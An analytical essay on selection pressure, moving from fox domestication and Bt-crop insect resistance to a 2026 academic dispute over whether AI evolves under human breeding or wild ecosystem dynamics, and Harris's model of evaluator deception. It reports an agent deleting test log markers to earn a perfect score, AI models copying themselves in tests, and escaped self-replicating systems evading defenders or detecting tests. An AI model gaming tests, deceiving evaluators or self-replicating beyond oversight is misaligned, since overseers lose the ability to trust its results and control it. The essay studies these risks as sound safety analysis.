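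A selector who controls breeding can reverse a trait within a few generations, but the foxes were an easy case. Fearful foxes could not breed outside the experiment. Their fear was easy to see, and a fox's reaction to a hand is close to the trait the experimenters wanted. Fearfulness probably gave the foxes no reproductive advantage either, since chronic stress limits reproduction in captivity. When Belyaev tried to breed wild river otters for tameness, few bred in captivity and he gave up.

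### Why partial killing breeds resistance

*Bacillus thuringiensis*, or Bt, is a soil bacterium whose proteins kill certain insects but don't harm people. Since 1996 farmers have planted crops that make these proteins using genes from the bacterium. When a caterpillar eats the plant, the protein binds to its gut wall and opens pores in the cells, which kills the caterpillar. A mutation that stops the protein from binding can save the insect. The entomologist Bruce Tabashnik (2025) writes in *Global Patterns of Insect Resistance to Bt Crops* that early models predicted resistance in as little as three years.

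In the simplest case, one gene controls resistance. Each insect has two copies of it, and each copy is either resistant ($r$) or susceptible ($s$). If one copy in 1,000 is $r$, then out of a million insects, about one is $rr$ and about 2,000 are $rs$. Almost all resistant copies are in $rs$ insects, so at first the spread of resistance depends mostly on how well those insects survive.

A weak dose gives $rs$ insects an advantage over $ss$ insects. Suppose the crop kills 90% of $ss$ insects, half of $rs$ insects and no $rr$ insects. The frequency of $r$ then rises about fivefold in the first generation and passes one half in the fifth. The pink bollworm, a moth whose caterpillars feed inside cotton bolls, has five generations a year in Arizona.

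A high enough dose also kills the $rs$ insects and so removes this advantage, but that isn't enough to prevent resistance. If every plant makes the toxin, only $rr$ insects survive. Any that mate will have only $rr$ offspring, so the next generation will be fully resistant.

Farmers therefore also plant a refuge of ordinary plants, where susceptible insects survive in large numbers. The rare $rr$ survivor from the Bt field then almost always mates with an $ss$ insect from the refuge. All of their offspring are $rs$, and the high dose kills those that feed on Bt plants. If $r$ starts at the same frequency as before, with a 20% refuge and a dose that kills every $ss$ and $rs$ insect on the Bt crop, its frequency takes more than 250 generations to pass one half, which is over 50 years at five generations a year.

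The refuge works this well only because insects mate. If they reproduced by exact copying, all of a resistant insect's offspring would be resistant, and even with the 20% refuge, the ratio of resistant to susceptible insects would grow fivefold every generation.

A large enough refuge can even reverse resistance, because resistant insects often do worse than susceptible ones on ordinary plants. Let $g$ be the success of $rr$ insects on ordinary plants and $b$ their success on Bt plants, both relative to $ss$ insects on ordinary plants. If the refuge is a share $f$ of the crop, resistance costs $rr$ insects $f(1-g)$ and gains them $(1-f)b$. The two balance when the refuge share is

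$$f^* = \frac{b}{b + 1 - g}$$

and selection works against resistance in any larger refuge.

Carrière and Tabashnik (2023), in *Fitness Costs and Incomplete Resistance Associated with Delayed Evolution of Practical Resistance*, collected measurements of both quantities. Resistance reduced insects' fitness on ordinary food by 14% where it had become a practical problem and by 30% elsewhere. The second figure leaves out one species, and the difference fell just short of statistical significance. Resistant insects' survival on Bt plants was 76% of their survival on ordinary plants where resistance was a practical problem, and 43% elsewhere. With these averages, the formula gives break-even refuges of 82% and 50%. Few farmers would leave half of their crop unprotected, so most refuges are likely to delay resistance rather than reverse it.

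### What happened in the fields

The pink bollworm provides the best comparison, because the United States, China and India all grew Bt cotton but managed it differently. In Arizona, regulators required refuges and most growers planted them. Ordinary cotton made up more than 25% of the state's cotton area every year from 1996 to 2005, and the insects remained susceptible to Bt. From 2006 an eradication programme largely replaced the refuges with sterile moths, releasing 11.4 billion by 2014. A resistant moth that mated with a sterile one left no offspring. Inspectors found no larvae in the 86,413 cotton bolls they checked between 2010 and 2018, and the US government declared the pest eradicated from the country's cotton-growing areas in 2018.

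India required a refuge of at least 20%, but farmers widely ignored the rule. Researchers found resistance to the original toxin in insects collected in 2008, six years after legal planting began. Indian farmers started planting cotton with two toxins in 2006, and resistance to both was widespread by 2015.

China had no refuge requirement. In the Yangtze River Valley, only about 13% of the cotton was ordinary in the late 2000s, and resistance had begun to rise. Farmers then switched to cheaper hybrid seed that produced about 25% ordinary plants, scattered through each field, and resistance fell back between 2011 and 2015. Tabashnik and Carrière (2019), in *Global Patterns of Resistance to Bt Crops Highlighting Pink Bollworm*, note that the farmers created this refuge unknowingly while seeking short-term gain. The refuge was much smaller than the 50% break-even figure above, so resistance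 presumably reduced these insects' survival and reproduction more than average.

*Molecular Genetic Basis of Lab- and Field-Selected Bt Resistance in Pink Bollworm* (Fabrick, Li and colleagues, 2023) attributes these different outcomes to management. Genetics was another possible explanation, since the pink bollworm may have originated in or near India and might be more genetically varied there, but the study found that mutations in the same two genes were associated with resistance in all three countries.

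Farmers' incentives also differed between India and China. A farmer who plants a refuge bears the full loss from damaged cotton but shares the benefit with every neighbour. India's rule required farmers to act against their short-term interest and too few did, whereas the Chinese seed paid for itself.

Refuges have also worked under worse conditions than the theory assumes. *Refuges of conventional host plants counter dominant resistance of cotton bollworm* (Guan, Dai and colleagues, 2023) tracks a mutation in northern China. A single copy is enough to protect an insect, so a high dose doesn't kill the $rs$ insects. The mutation's frequency rose from 0.1% in 2006 to 10% in 2016 and stayed there until 2020. Over that period farmers were replacing cotton with maize and other crops for economic reasons, which raised the effective refuge from an average of 66% before 2016 to 85% afterwards. In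 the researchers' simulation without refuges, the mutation passed 75% within a year. The evidence that refuges stopped the rise comes from a model, but the researchers also found that changes in insecticide spraying couldn't explain why the rise stopped.

*Global Patterns of Insect Resistance to Transgenic Bt Crops*, a 2023 review, has the fullest worldwide count. It covers 73 cases, each being one pest species' response to one toxin in one country. By 2020, 26 of these cases showed practical resistance, up from three in 2005. Practical resistance means that more than half the insects in at least one population are resistant and the crop protects less well. Another 17 cases showed early signs of resistance, and 30 showed no loss of susceptibility. *Evaluating cross-resistance and synergy between Vip3Aa and Cry proteins from Bt* (Wang, Kerns and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of practical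 resistance cases at 35 or more. These still involve 11 species, so the recent growth comes mostly from the same species resisting more toxins or appearing as resistant in more countries.

Incomplete suppression of a freely breeding population therefore favours the individuals that escape it, although resistance took decades to appear in some places and hasn't yet appeared in others. Killing more insects was not enough to prevent resistance. The places that did best also kept enough susceptible insects alive to dilute the resistant ones or, in Arizona's later years, released many sterile insects to mate with them.

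### Adding more toxins

The other main defence is to put two or more toxins in the same plant, so that an insect resistant to one dies from another. Like Hendrycks's layered checks, the toxins work best when they fail independently. Pests should still be susceptible to every toxin when farmers introduce the combination.

Australian cotton growers met this condition. They kept refuges of at least 70% while their cotton had one toxin, then switched completely to two toxins in 2004 and to three in 2016. Their bollworms are still susceptible to all three. In the United States, the minimum refuge for one-toxin cotton was 4%, and a related pest, the corn earworm, was resistant by 2002. Growers then planted one-toxin and two-toxin cotton alongside each other for eight years, and the earworm became resistant to both toxins. Tabashnik says a later three-toxin cotton was effectively a one-toxin product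 against many populations. The two pests are different species, so the refuges may not explain the whole difference.

The remaining toxin, Vip3Aa, still mostly works in the United States, but there are early signs of resistance. Wang and colleagues bred five strains of corn earworm that resisted Vip3Aa and tested them against older Bt toxins. In 23 comparisons with a susceptible strain, resistance to the older toxin was higher in seven, lower in seven and not significantly different in nine. One strain was 65 times as resistant to one older toxin, and another was 17 times as susceptible to a different one. Some of the increases may be resistance the insects' ancestors had already evolved in the field. If the other changes are correlated responses, selection by one toxin can make a pest easier or harder to kill with another, and farmers can't tell which without testing.

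## Breeding or wild evolution: the dispute over AI

Much of the dispute about selection and AI is over whether AI developers are more like the fox breeders, who controlled reproduction, or the cotton farmers, who didn't, and how easily developers could lose such control. The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich raised the question in reply to Hendrycks. Two evolutionary biologists and an AI researcher answered them in April 2026, and the argument continued into the summer.

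### Darwinian spaces and domesticated AI

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions, but they think we can infer little from this about what will evolve. They use a framework from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who places evolving populations in a "Darwinian space" whose dimensions are ways a population can be more or less like a textbook case of natural selection. One dimension is how accurately parents pass on their traits. Another is how much an individual's success depends on its own traits rather than luck. A third is whether small changes in design usually cause small changes in fitness, so that a population can improve step by step. Most computer viruses are a marginal case, because they copy themselves but don't mutate. Empires are also marginal, because they grow at each other's expense but don't have clear offspring.

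For AI, Boudry and Friederich consider foresight the most important dimension. Engineers direct evolution by choosing which changes to try and which results to keep. The second choice matters more. A dog breeder who has no control over mutations can still produce gentle dogs by breeding only from gentle ones.

Boudry and Friederich's main charge against Hendrycks is that he changes the meaning of "natural selection" partway through. He shows that AI undergoes selection under a definition that applies whoever does the selecting, but his prediction that AI will be selfish relies on what selection produces when nobody directs it. Dogs also meet the definition, but many breeds are meek and obedient because people often kill dogs that attack humans or stop them from breeding. Hendrycks had set aside the distinction between directed and undirected selection because it has little theoretical importance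 in biology. Boudry and Friederich agree about the biology but reply that predictions about behaviour depend on the distinction.

The charge succeeds against the examples of lions and parasites. It is weaker against Hendrycks's comparison between a law-abiding agent and one that breaks the law when it expects to profit, because that comparison holds even when humans do the selecting, as long as they look only at results.

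Boudry and Friederich call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction. By this test, house cats are only partly domesticated, since most choose their own mates. AI is domesticated, because people decided to build GPT-5; it did not arise from GPT-4 copying itself and competing with other models.

Domesticated AI need not be safe. An army could breed AI systems for lethality, just as people have bred some dogs for fighting. Boudry and Friederich also agree with Hendrycks that AIs would be very dangerous if they "went feral", meaning they copied themselves and competed for computing power and money without supervision. They disagree with him about whether competition between companies already amounts to something similar. They point to aviation and nuclear power, which became safer in competitive industries because customers, regulators and liability law all favoured safety.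 They admit AI may be harder to regulate. Engineers can list the main ways a reactor fails but not all the ways a general-purpose AI might, and developers don't fully understand how their own models work.

### The breeder and ecosystem scenarios

Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry replied in April 2026 with *Evolvable AI: Threats of a new major transition in evolution*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS). Müller studies the evolution of viruses, Steels founded an AI laboratory in Brussels, and Szathmáry is known for work on evolution's major transitions, such as the one from single cells to bodies. They distinguish two scenarios that closely match domestication and ferality. In a breeder scenario, people set the selection criteria and control copying. In an ecosystem scenario, systems copy themselves and no person sets the criteria, so whatever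 spreads best becomes common.

Their evidence about ecosystems includes Tierra, a simulated world that Tom Ray designed more than 30 years ago. As The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* recounts, small programs in Tierra copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time, and Ray set no goals for them. Some became parasites, which skipped the resource-intensive steps of copying and took what they needed from their neighbours. The neighbours evolved resistance, and then new parasites evolved that exploited the old ones. Tierra is good evidence that selfish traits can arise without intelligence or malice, but weaker evidence about what would happen to people, who weren't part of the simulation and could switch it off.

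Müller and his co-authors also expect AI to evolve faster than organisms do. A language model might work out what ability it needs in order to spread, then find code that provides it. They compare this to bacteria picking up antibiotic resistance genes from quite different bacteria. Boudry and Friederich had argued from such borrowing that natural selection explains less about AI than about animals. Both points can be true, because borrowing also lets a harmful trait reach many lineages quickly once one has it.

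The paper's boldest suggestion is that evolvable AI could be another major transition in evolution. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) calls the analysis of the two scenarios sound but questions this suggestion, because the trends it relies on, such as growing complexity, also occur in ordinary evolution. The argument about risk doesn't depend on whether evolvable AI is a major transition. Rabies is not one, but it changes the behaviour of much cleverer animals in ways that help it spread.

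### Who sets the Darwin Gödel Machine's criteria

The two sides interpret the Darwin Gödel Machine, the research system whose agents rewrite their own code, in opposite ways. Its name refers to the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's idea of a program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove the change is an improvement. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, a description by one of the developers, calls the assumption behind such proofs impractical, so the real system uses tests instead. The system keeps an archive of coding agents and picks one as a parent. The parent edits its own code to produce a new agent, which attempts a set of programming tasks. The system adds the new agent to the archive if it is viable and otherwise discards it.

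Müller and his co-authors think techniques like this bring AI closer to an ecosystem scenario. They stress that the process improves the agents' coding ability, which the agents also use to modify themselves. Boudry replies in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that people chose the tests. These are SWE-bench, in which agents fix software bugs, and Polyglot, a set of coding challenges. An agent's scores on them largely determine whether it reproduces.

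*Darwin Godel Machine* (2025), the developers' paper, supports Boudry. The agents can't edit the fixed rules for choosing parents and maintaining the archive, although the developers mention changing this in future work. People set the criteria and control the copying, so this is a breeder scenario.

It is also the system in which an agent got a perfect score by deleting the log markers that a test relied on. The score rewarded a trait that nobody wanted. Boudry is therefore right about who was in charge, but Müller and his co-authors are also right that breeding can go wrong. Controlling the selection criteria protects people only to the extent that the trait they can see matches the one they want.

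Other systems give agents more freedom. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes two, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, that can edit the procedure by which they modify themselves. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* adds the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by the productivity of clades, each made up of an agent and its descendants. Live-SWE-Agent rewrites its own tools while working on a task. This freedom isn't enough to make an ecosystem, because an agent that can change how it improves still doesn't choose what counts as an improvement. It would begin to choose if it could rewrite the tests that determine which versions survive, and it would escape the breeder's control entirely if versions that failed the tests could keep themselves running.

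### Capability and control

Müller and his co-authors think that comparisons with farm animals give false reassurance. Farmers have bred animals for traits such as milk yield or coat colour, which don't help an animal to escape. AI developers select for cognitive ability, and people control other animals largely because they have more of it. Boudry answers that chess programs have been getting stronger for decades and now far outplay every grandmaster, but are no harder to control. In his view, intelligence doesn't bring a desire to dominate. Someone has to program that desire, or blind selection has to produce it over thousands of generations.

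The two sides are partly addressing different questions, because one is concerned with an AI's ability to escape control and the other with its inclination to do so. Chess programs are weak evidence about ability, since even the best one only outputs moves. But a coding agent that gets better at finding flaws in software also gets better at finding flaws in the software that confines it. Boudry has the better case on inclination, because skill alone doesn't give an agent a reason to escape. Still, an agent can evade control without wanting power, since the one that deleted the log markers only had to be good at raising its score.

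Developers can also partly measure whether selection for capability makes AI harder to control. In the foxes, selection for tameness changed stress hormones because the two were genetically associated. Similarly, selection for capability will reduce control if more capable variants tend to be less controllable. Developers can reject variants that are capable but hard to control. Doing so would sacrifice some capability, which a firm in close competition may be reluctant to give up. The method would also work only for the kinds of controllability that show up in tests.

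### Many breeders

Another objection is that Boudry and Friederich assume central control over copying. Anyone can copy and modify an AI model whose files are public, and users, hobbyists and competitors all influence which versions spread. Selection also happens in stages. A firm may select a model for docility, then a platform may select versions that hold people's attention, and criminals may select versions that are good at hacking. Müller and his co-authors think this looks more like ecology than farming.

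Boudry replies that selection by many people is still breeding. Thousands of people created medieval crop varieties and dog breeds through separate decisions, often without any plan. He adds that they bred dogs in many different directions, so a variety of selectors should make AI less likely to converge on one selfish type.

Variety makes it less likely that a dangerous type becomes the norm, but more likely that one exists. If 1,000 people independently modify a model and each has a 0.1% chance of producing something dangerous, there is a 63% chance that at least one does. A single harmful system may not matter much if it depends on customers, since people can refuse to use it, but it may be enough to do harm if it can copy itself. Many selectors can also act like a single breeder if they all reward the same thing, such as the time users spend with a chatbot.

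Boudry accepts that people may breed AIs for harmful purposes, much as tobacco companies design cigarettes to be addictive, but he objects to calling the resulting traits selfish. He thinks this is like saying that a poodle's genes manipulate people into liking fluffy dogs, when people simply chose fluffy dogs. The disagreement is mostly about words, since an addictive chatbot that spreads at its users' expense has a selfish trait in the broad sense, whoever profits from it. But Boudry's distinction is useful in practice, because the law can act against a company that breeds addictive chatbots, whereas nobody is responsible for a wild parasite.

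### What happens if control is imperfect

Müller and his co-authors warn that any imperfect control over AI reproduction will favour systems that can evade it, much as pesticides favour resistant insects. Boudry agrees, and thinks some AI systems will probably go feral at some point, through an accident or because someone releases them. He expects an arms race to follow, like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has lasted decades without a truly catastrophic outcome. Well-behaved AIs would help hunt down the feral ones. He adds that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction.

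The biology of escaped animals and plants gives both sides some support. *Getting Back to Nature*, a review of the subject, notes that domestication can make organisms less able to thrive in nature, but that many have gone feral anyway.

A rough calculation shows that control does not have to be perfect. Suppose that 1,000 copies of an AI system get loose, and that each copy makes two more unless defenders remove it first. If defenders remove 90% of copies in time, the average copy makes only 0.2 new ones, and the population dies out after about 250 further copies. If one new copy in 10,000 is much harder to detect, the chance that such a variant appears before then is only 2.5%. If defenders remove 60% of copies, the average copy makes 0.8 new ones. The original system still dies out, but only after about 4,000 further copies, and the chance of a harder-to-detect variant rises to 33%.

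Imperfect control can therefore succeed if it is strong and starts while the population is small. The result depends heavily on how often better-hidden variants appear. If the AI can redesign itself on purpose and one copy in 100 is harder to detect, there is a 92% chance that such a copy appears, even when defenders remove 90% of copies. This is a reason to doubt that computer viruses are a good guide, because although some mutate their own code, they can't study the defences and plan a way around them.

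### The July reply

Boudry published another version of his essay in Quillette as *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), then condensed the essay into a commentary for PNAS. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry answered in July with *Reply to Boudry* (2026). They argued that even breeding can fail, because evaluators of complex AI systems can observe only behaviour, which biologists call the phenotype, and will therefore miss failures that are catastrophic but rare.

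A system that passes 10,000 independent tests without a failure could still have a true failure rate as high as about 1 in 3,300, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, a system performing 100 million tasks a day would fail about 30,000 times a day. The estimate assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the system behaves the same way in both.

Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, responds that breeders have always worked this way. For thousands of years they selected dogs by appearance and behaviour, with no knowledge of genetics. He grants that this carries some risk. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because a hidden flaw in an AI model is present in every copy, not just in one animal. But evaluators may not always be limited to observing behaviour. Researchers have made some progress in reading the internal workings of models, as Boudry and Friederich acknowledge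 in a footnote.

The July reply also argues that the ecosystem scenario is closer than Boudry thinks, and mentions that AI models have already copied themselves in tests. Müller and colleagues say that this ability would allow wild evolution to begin, but isn't itself a product of evolution. For a population to last, the copies would also have to keep running. The Brighter Side of News reports that the April paper lists self-maintenance as a threshold AI hasn't crossed, since people still maintain it.

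The April paper asked whether AI was nearing a "Wuhan moment". Boudry objected that the virus behind COVID-19 came from a lineage that had evolved in the wild for a very long time, whereas AI has no such history. Müller and colleagues replied that they had meant that people knew the routes by which new animal diseases emerge and could have regulated them more strictly. Boudry doubts that anyone knew all the routes. His original objection still has some force, because it suggests that a newly escaped AI would be badly adapted to life in the wild. How long it stayed that way would depend on how well it could redesign itself.

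Finally, Müller and colleagues argue from precaution. They cite the 1992 Rio Declaration, which says that a lack of full scientific certainty is no excuse for postponing cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. When society could collapse, they say, policy should be based on the worst outcome that experts consider possible. Hendrycks, an AI safety expert, shares their intuition that regulation is urgent, and they say this agreement should be alarming.

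Boudry replies that caution can also kill. He says opposition to a genetically modified rice rich in vitamin A left tens of thousands of children stunted or blind. He also cites the suspension of a COVID vaccine in several countries over blood clots, which COVID itself caused far more often. But he takes seriously a narrower precautionary principle from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, which applies only to catastrophic and irreversible risks.

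The Rio wording supports Boudry more than Müller and colleagues suggest, because it covers only cost-effective measures, so someone still has to compare costs. The shared intuition isn't strong evidence either, since the PNAS paper cites Hendrycks and may not have reached it independently. But some precautions cost little, and Boudry himself supports one of them, a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents into the wild. Precaution would matter more for expensive measures, such as licensing AI developers, but the two sides haven't compared the costs of those in any detail.

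### Whether AI systems have anything at stake

Boudry also questions whether AI has goals in the sense that evolved animals do. An animal has a lasting drive to survive in every situation, while a language model has narrow aims that depend on what someone has asked it to do, and it does nothing unless asked. When a model seems to deceive someone, he argues, it is imitating text by people who deceive, and it gains nothing if the deception works.

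He draws on the engineer Eric Drexler, known for early work on nanotechnology. Drexler's newsletter essay *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* (2025) starts from the observation that every intelligence people have known arose through biological evolution. Drexler thinks this has given people misleading intuitions about AI. In the passages Boudry quotes, Drexler points out that selection in AI development acts on parameters, architectures and training procedures, not on whole systems struggling to survive. A single AI product may also consist of dozens of specialised models that start up for one task and then disappear, with no lasting entity that could want to preserve itself.

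This is a good reason to doubt that AI systems will automatically fight to stay switched on, but a weaker reason to doubt that selection will spread harmful traits, because selection doesn't require anything to have a stake in the outcome. Tierra's parasites spread without wanting anything, and Boudry accepts that a virus can do plenty of harm without wanting to. A prompt or a tool can spread just as a whole system can, and the Darwin Gödel Machine does select whole agents. Boudry's claim that a model gains nothing from deceiving people is true within one conversation, but not if developers train the next version on the conversations that people liked.

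In *Engineering and Responsibility*, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson objects to applying biological metaphors to systems that people engineer, and rejects the phrase "human-AI co-evolution" in particular. She argues that the power to engineer AI gives people a kind of responsibility that they don't have for true evolution. This is a useful warning, because a company could say that a harmful product evolved when the company had in fact chosen what to reward. But evolutionary terms also help to explain results that no engineer intended, such as the deleted log markers. The developers who wrote that test are still responsible for it, and thinking about selection could have helped them expect the problem.

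### Gates, records and thresholds

Müller and colleagues propose three kinds of intervention, each aimed at one part of the evolutionary process. Gating replication means a person must approve before an AI system can deploy itself or run on new machines. Treating model variants as genetic material means recording where each variant came from and reviewing modifications before they spread, including merged models and adapters (small add-on files that change how a model behaves). Reshaping selection means changing which systems succeed, for example by testing routinely for deception so that deceptive systems do worse. They also recommend licensing, staged releases and audits. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a press release from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, adds that human control over AI reproduction must be centralised and "absolute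 and complete".

Nobody can now fully control models that people have already downloaded. Gates could still work well for the largest models, which few organisations have the computing power to run. Records wouldn't prevent anyone from making a harmful variant, but they would help people find its relatives. If someone discovered a hidden flaw in a model with 146 derivatives, for example, a family tree would show which ones to check. Deception tests are the riskiest of the three, because they also reward systems that are better at passing them.

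Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, find the two scenarios useful but too vague for regulators, who need to know when a system has become evolvable enough to require controls. They propose an "evolvability risk assessment" that examines five properties:

- whether the system can copy itself or start new instances without a person
- whether its prompts, memories, tools or code persist and pass to later versions
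- whether it has ways to vary, such as rewriting or merging
- whether rewards, benchmarks, users or markets favour some variants over others
- whether it can act on its surroundings, for instance through web browsers, cloud computing or robots

To show why this is urgent, Rana and Singh cite Continual Harness, a system in which an agent keeps revising its own prompt, skills and memory during one continuous run. They also want developers of high-impact agents to keep lineage records, and release to depend on fixed rules. An agent couldn't acquire cloud computing by itself or deploy itself without supervision. Developers would have to be able to revoke each variant, and would test in advance that it accepts shutdown even in unfamiliar conditions.

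Some of the five properties separate dangerous systems from ordinary ones much better than others. Almost any public family of models already has inheritance, variation and selection, because people fine-tune the models, merge them and keep the popular ones. The Darwin Gödel Machine also has all three, but it runs inside a sandbox, and a fixed program controls which agents reproduce. The first and last properties, which concern what a system can do without people, are therefore the most useful for telling dangerous systems apart from ordinary ones.

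Rana and Singh ask for measurable thresholds but offer mostly yes-or-no rules. Regulators could try to estimate how many further copies the average copy of a system would make without approval. An escaped population shrinks if this number is below one, and grows until something stops it if the number is above one. Testers could estimate it in a sealed environment before release, although a system that detected the test might copy itself less there than outside.

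## When evaluators can be deceived: a mathematical model and a training accident

Boudry and Friederich argue that breeders who can't control which variants arise can still shape a population by choosing which ones to keep. In April 2026, Harris, of University College London's institute of neurology, published a mathematical model of this situation, in which AI systems design their own successors and people decide how much computing power those successors get. The model partly supports Boudry and Friederich. Under certain conditions, the systems eventually score as high as possible on whatever people reward. But if evaluators reward systems that fool them, the population also becomes as good as possible at fooling them.

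### Programs that design their successors

Mutations in DNA are small, random and roughly reversible, whereas an AI could design a successor that has almost nothing in common with it. Harris therefore represents AI evolution as a tree that keeps branching, in which each point is a program and its branches lead to the successors it might propose. No program appears twice. There are enough different programs to allow this, since the number that fit in one terabyte has about 2.4 trillion digits.

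Two quantities determine what happens in each generation. $Q_{nm}$ is the probability that program $m$ proposes program $n$ as its successor. This depends on $m$'s code, and people can't control it. The fitness $f_m$ is the amount of computing power that people give to $m$'s successors. They might base it on how well $m$ does some other job, or on their impression after talking to it. If $y_m(t)$ is the amount of program $m$ running in generation $t$, then

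$$y_n(t+1) = \sum_m Q_{nm}\, f_m\, y_m(t)$$

For example, suppose a program has fitness 2 and proposes successor A three quarters of the time and successor B the rest of the time. One unit of that program leaves 1.5 units of A and 0.5 units of B.

Harris shows that average fitness need not rise even though people give more computing power to fitter programs. The simplest example is a tree without branches, in which every program proposes a single successor slightly worse than itself. People can cut off a program's computing power, but they have no better program to give it to. Less extreme cases are easy to imagine, because a program can be excellent at its job and bad at designing other programs.

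Something similar happens in biology when mutation is frequent. A very fit type can lose to a less fit one if most of its mutated offspring do badly while most of the other type's do fine. Biologists call this "survival of the flattest", and experiments with viruses have confirmed it.

A program's long-run success therefore depends on its descendants as well as itself. Harris measures this with the lineage exponent:

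$$g_n = \lim_{s \to \infty} Z_n(s)^{1/s}$$

Here $Z_n(s)$ is the total amount of descendants that one unit of program $n$ has after $s$ generations. It is the product of the lineage's average fitness in each of those generations, so $g_n$ is the lineage's typical growth factor per generation. Suppose one program has fitness 3 but all its descendants have fitness 1, while a rival and all its descendants have fitness 1.5. The first lineage leads for two generations, with 3 units against the rival's 1.5 and then 2.25. In the third generation the rival lineage reaches about 3.4 units, and it stays ahead from then on because its exponent $g_n$ is 1.5 and the first lineage's is 1.

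Bad generations count heavily because growth multiplies from one generation to the next. A lineage whose average fitness alternates between 4 and 1 has an exponent of 2, so it eventually loses to one with a steady fitness of 2.2, even though the mean of 4 and 1 is 2.5.

A program's descendants can never have a higher exponent than the program itself, because everything that descends from them also descends from it. If every lineage has an exponent (some fluctuate too wildly to have one), any branch with a lower exponent than the original program eventually shrinks to a negligible share of the population, though it may look successful for many generations first.

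### How locking makes fitness converge

Harris adds two conditions that together guarantee high fitness. Fitness must be bounded, so that no reachable program exceeds some finite value $f^*$. And every program must have at least a fixed probability $\eta$ of proposing a "locked" copy of itself, which has the same fitness and produces only more copies like it. Developers could probably approximate the second condition by archiving every model and reserving a small share of computing power for exact copies. Under both conditions, average fitness converges to $f^*$, and the share of programs with fitness noticeably below $f^*$ shrinks to zero.

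The proof works by dividing the population in two. Suppose the highest reachable fitness is 13 and 5% of each program's successors are locked copies. Call a program "secure" if it is locked and has fitness above 12.5. Three kinds of program aren't secure:

- Locked programs with fitness of 12.5 or less grow by a factor of at most 12.5 per generation.
- Unlocked programs with fitness of 12.5 or less also produce at most 12.5 successors each.
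- Unlocked programs with fitness above 12.5 produce at most 13, but 5% of those are secure copies, which leaves at most 12.35 in the non-secure group.

The non-secure group therefore grows by a factor of at most 12.5 per generation, and it gains no members from the secure group, because locked programs only copy themselves. Since 13 is the highest reachable fitness, some program gets close to it, say 12.9, and its locked copies multiply by 12.9 every generation. They outgrow the non-secure group, whose share of the population shrinks toward zero. The same argument works for any threshold between 12.35 and 13, so average fitness must approach 13.

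The theorem puts no limit on how long this takes. In the example, the number of locked copies relative to the non-secure group grows by at least 3.2% per generation. If they start at a millionth of that group's size, they might need about 440 generations to match it.

It isn't enough for each program to have a 5% chance of producing a successor at least as fit as itself. Under this weaker condition, Harris can guarantee only that the long-run growth factor is at least 5% of the maximum, or 0.65 in the example, and average fitness can oscillate for ever. The result also needs a ceiling on fitness. Without one, a new program can outgrow everything before it, including all the locked copies, and most of its own successors may be useless. If this keeps happening, a large share of the population can be useless in generation after generation. This is an argument for capping the computing power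 that any one program's successors receive.

High fitness is good for people only if fitter programs are also more useful. Harris shows that if a program's expected value to people is bounded and depends smoothly on its fitness, the population's expected value converges to the expected value at maximum fitness, which may be high or low. The guarantee also fails if a single bad program can cause a catastrophe. A harmful type could fall to one program in a million, but if 100 million programs were running, 100 of them would still be harmful.

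### A bonus for deceiving evaluators

Harris then supposes that a program's fitness has two sources:

$$f = f_C + f_D$$

A program earns computing power $f_C$ through genuine capability and $f_D$ by deceiving its evaluators. The model treats capability and deceptiveness as independent, so a deceptive program is neither better nor worse at designing capable successors. With bounded fitness and locking, $f_C$ and $f_D$ both converge to their highest reachable values.

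Suppose capability can contribute up to 10 to fitness and deception up to 3. Because the traits vary independently, a program can have the maximum of both, so the highest reachable fitness is 13. By the main theorem, average fitness approaches 13. If deception's average contribution stayed at 2, average fitness couldn't exceed 12, because capability can't contribute more than 10. The average contributions of both traits must therefore approach their maximums.

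Deception can also spread quickly. Once every program has a capability of 10, a fully deceptive one leaves 13 copies for every 10 that an honest one leaves. With exact copying, this 30% advantage takes deceivers from 1% of the population to half in 18 rounds. To stop the spread, an inspection would have to remove about 23% of deceivers each round. If capability later rose to 100 and the deception bonus stayed at 3, the advantage would be only 3% and the same spread would take 156 rounds. But the bonus may grow, since more capable systems are probably better at deceiving people.

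In this example people still get the most capable systems possible. They would do worse if deception reduced capability, which the model rules out. If each point of deception bonus reduced capability by half a point, the fittest programs would score 8.5 for capability and 3 for deception. Their total of 11.5 would exceed an honest program's 10, so selection would make the systems less capable as well as less honest.

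Penalties can reverse the result. Harris doesn't work through this case, but it follows from the theorem, because $f_D$ can include a penalty for getting caught. Suppose successful deception still adds 3 to a program's fitness, but getting caught subtracts 5. Deception then raises fitness on average only if evaluators catch it less than 37.5% of the time. If they catch it half the time, it lowers fitness by an average of 1, so a capable deceiver has a fitness of 9, compared with 10 for a capable honest program. The highest reachable value of $f_D$ is now zero, which honest programs achieve, so deceivers die out.

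This inference requires penalties that make every kind of deception AIs can discover unprofitable, because the theorem concerns the best reachable strategy, not the average one. Suppose evaluators catch nearly every kind of deception half the time, but catch one rare kind only 10% of the time. That kind has a net contribution of +2.2, so programs that use it have a fitness of 12.2 and take over, just as the harder-to-find variant does in the inspection example. Nobody can confirm that the penalties are sufficient by testing only the known kinds of deception. The inference also requires that some honest programs are reachable and that total fitness doesn't fall below zero.

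### Whether objective tests would help

Harris tentatively advises basing reproduction on objective criteria, such as automated benchmark scores, instead of human judgment. If no person's opinion affects fitness, selection stops favouring systems that deceive people. This would help against systems that win approval by flattering their evaluators.

Harris concedes that it wouldn't stop reward hacking, in which a system gets a high score without doing what the test was supposed to measure. The proof doesn't depend on the evaluators being human. If $f_D$ is the bonus for exploiting flaws in an automated test, the same theorem implies that selection will maximise that bonus. For example, the agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine that deleted its log markers was taking an automated test.

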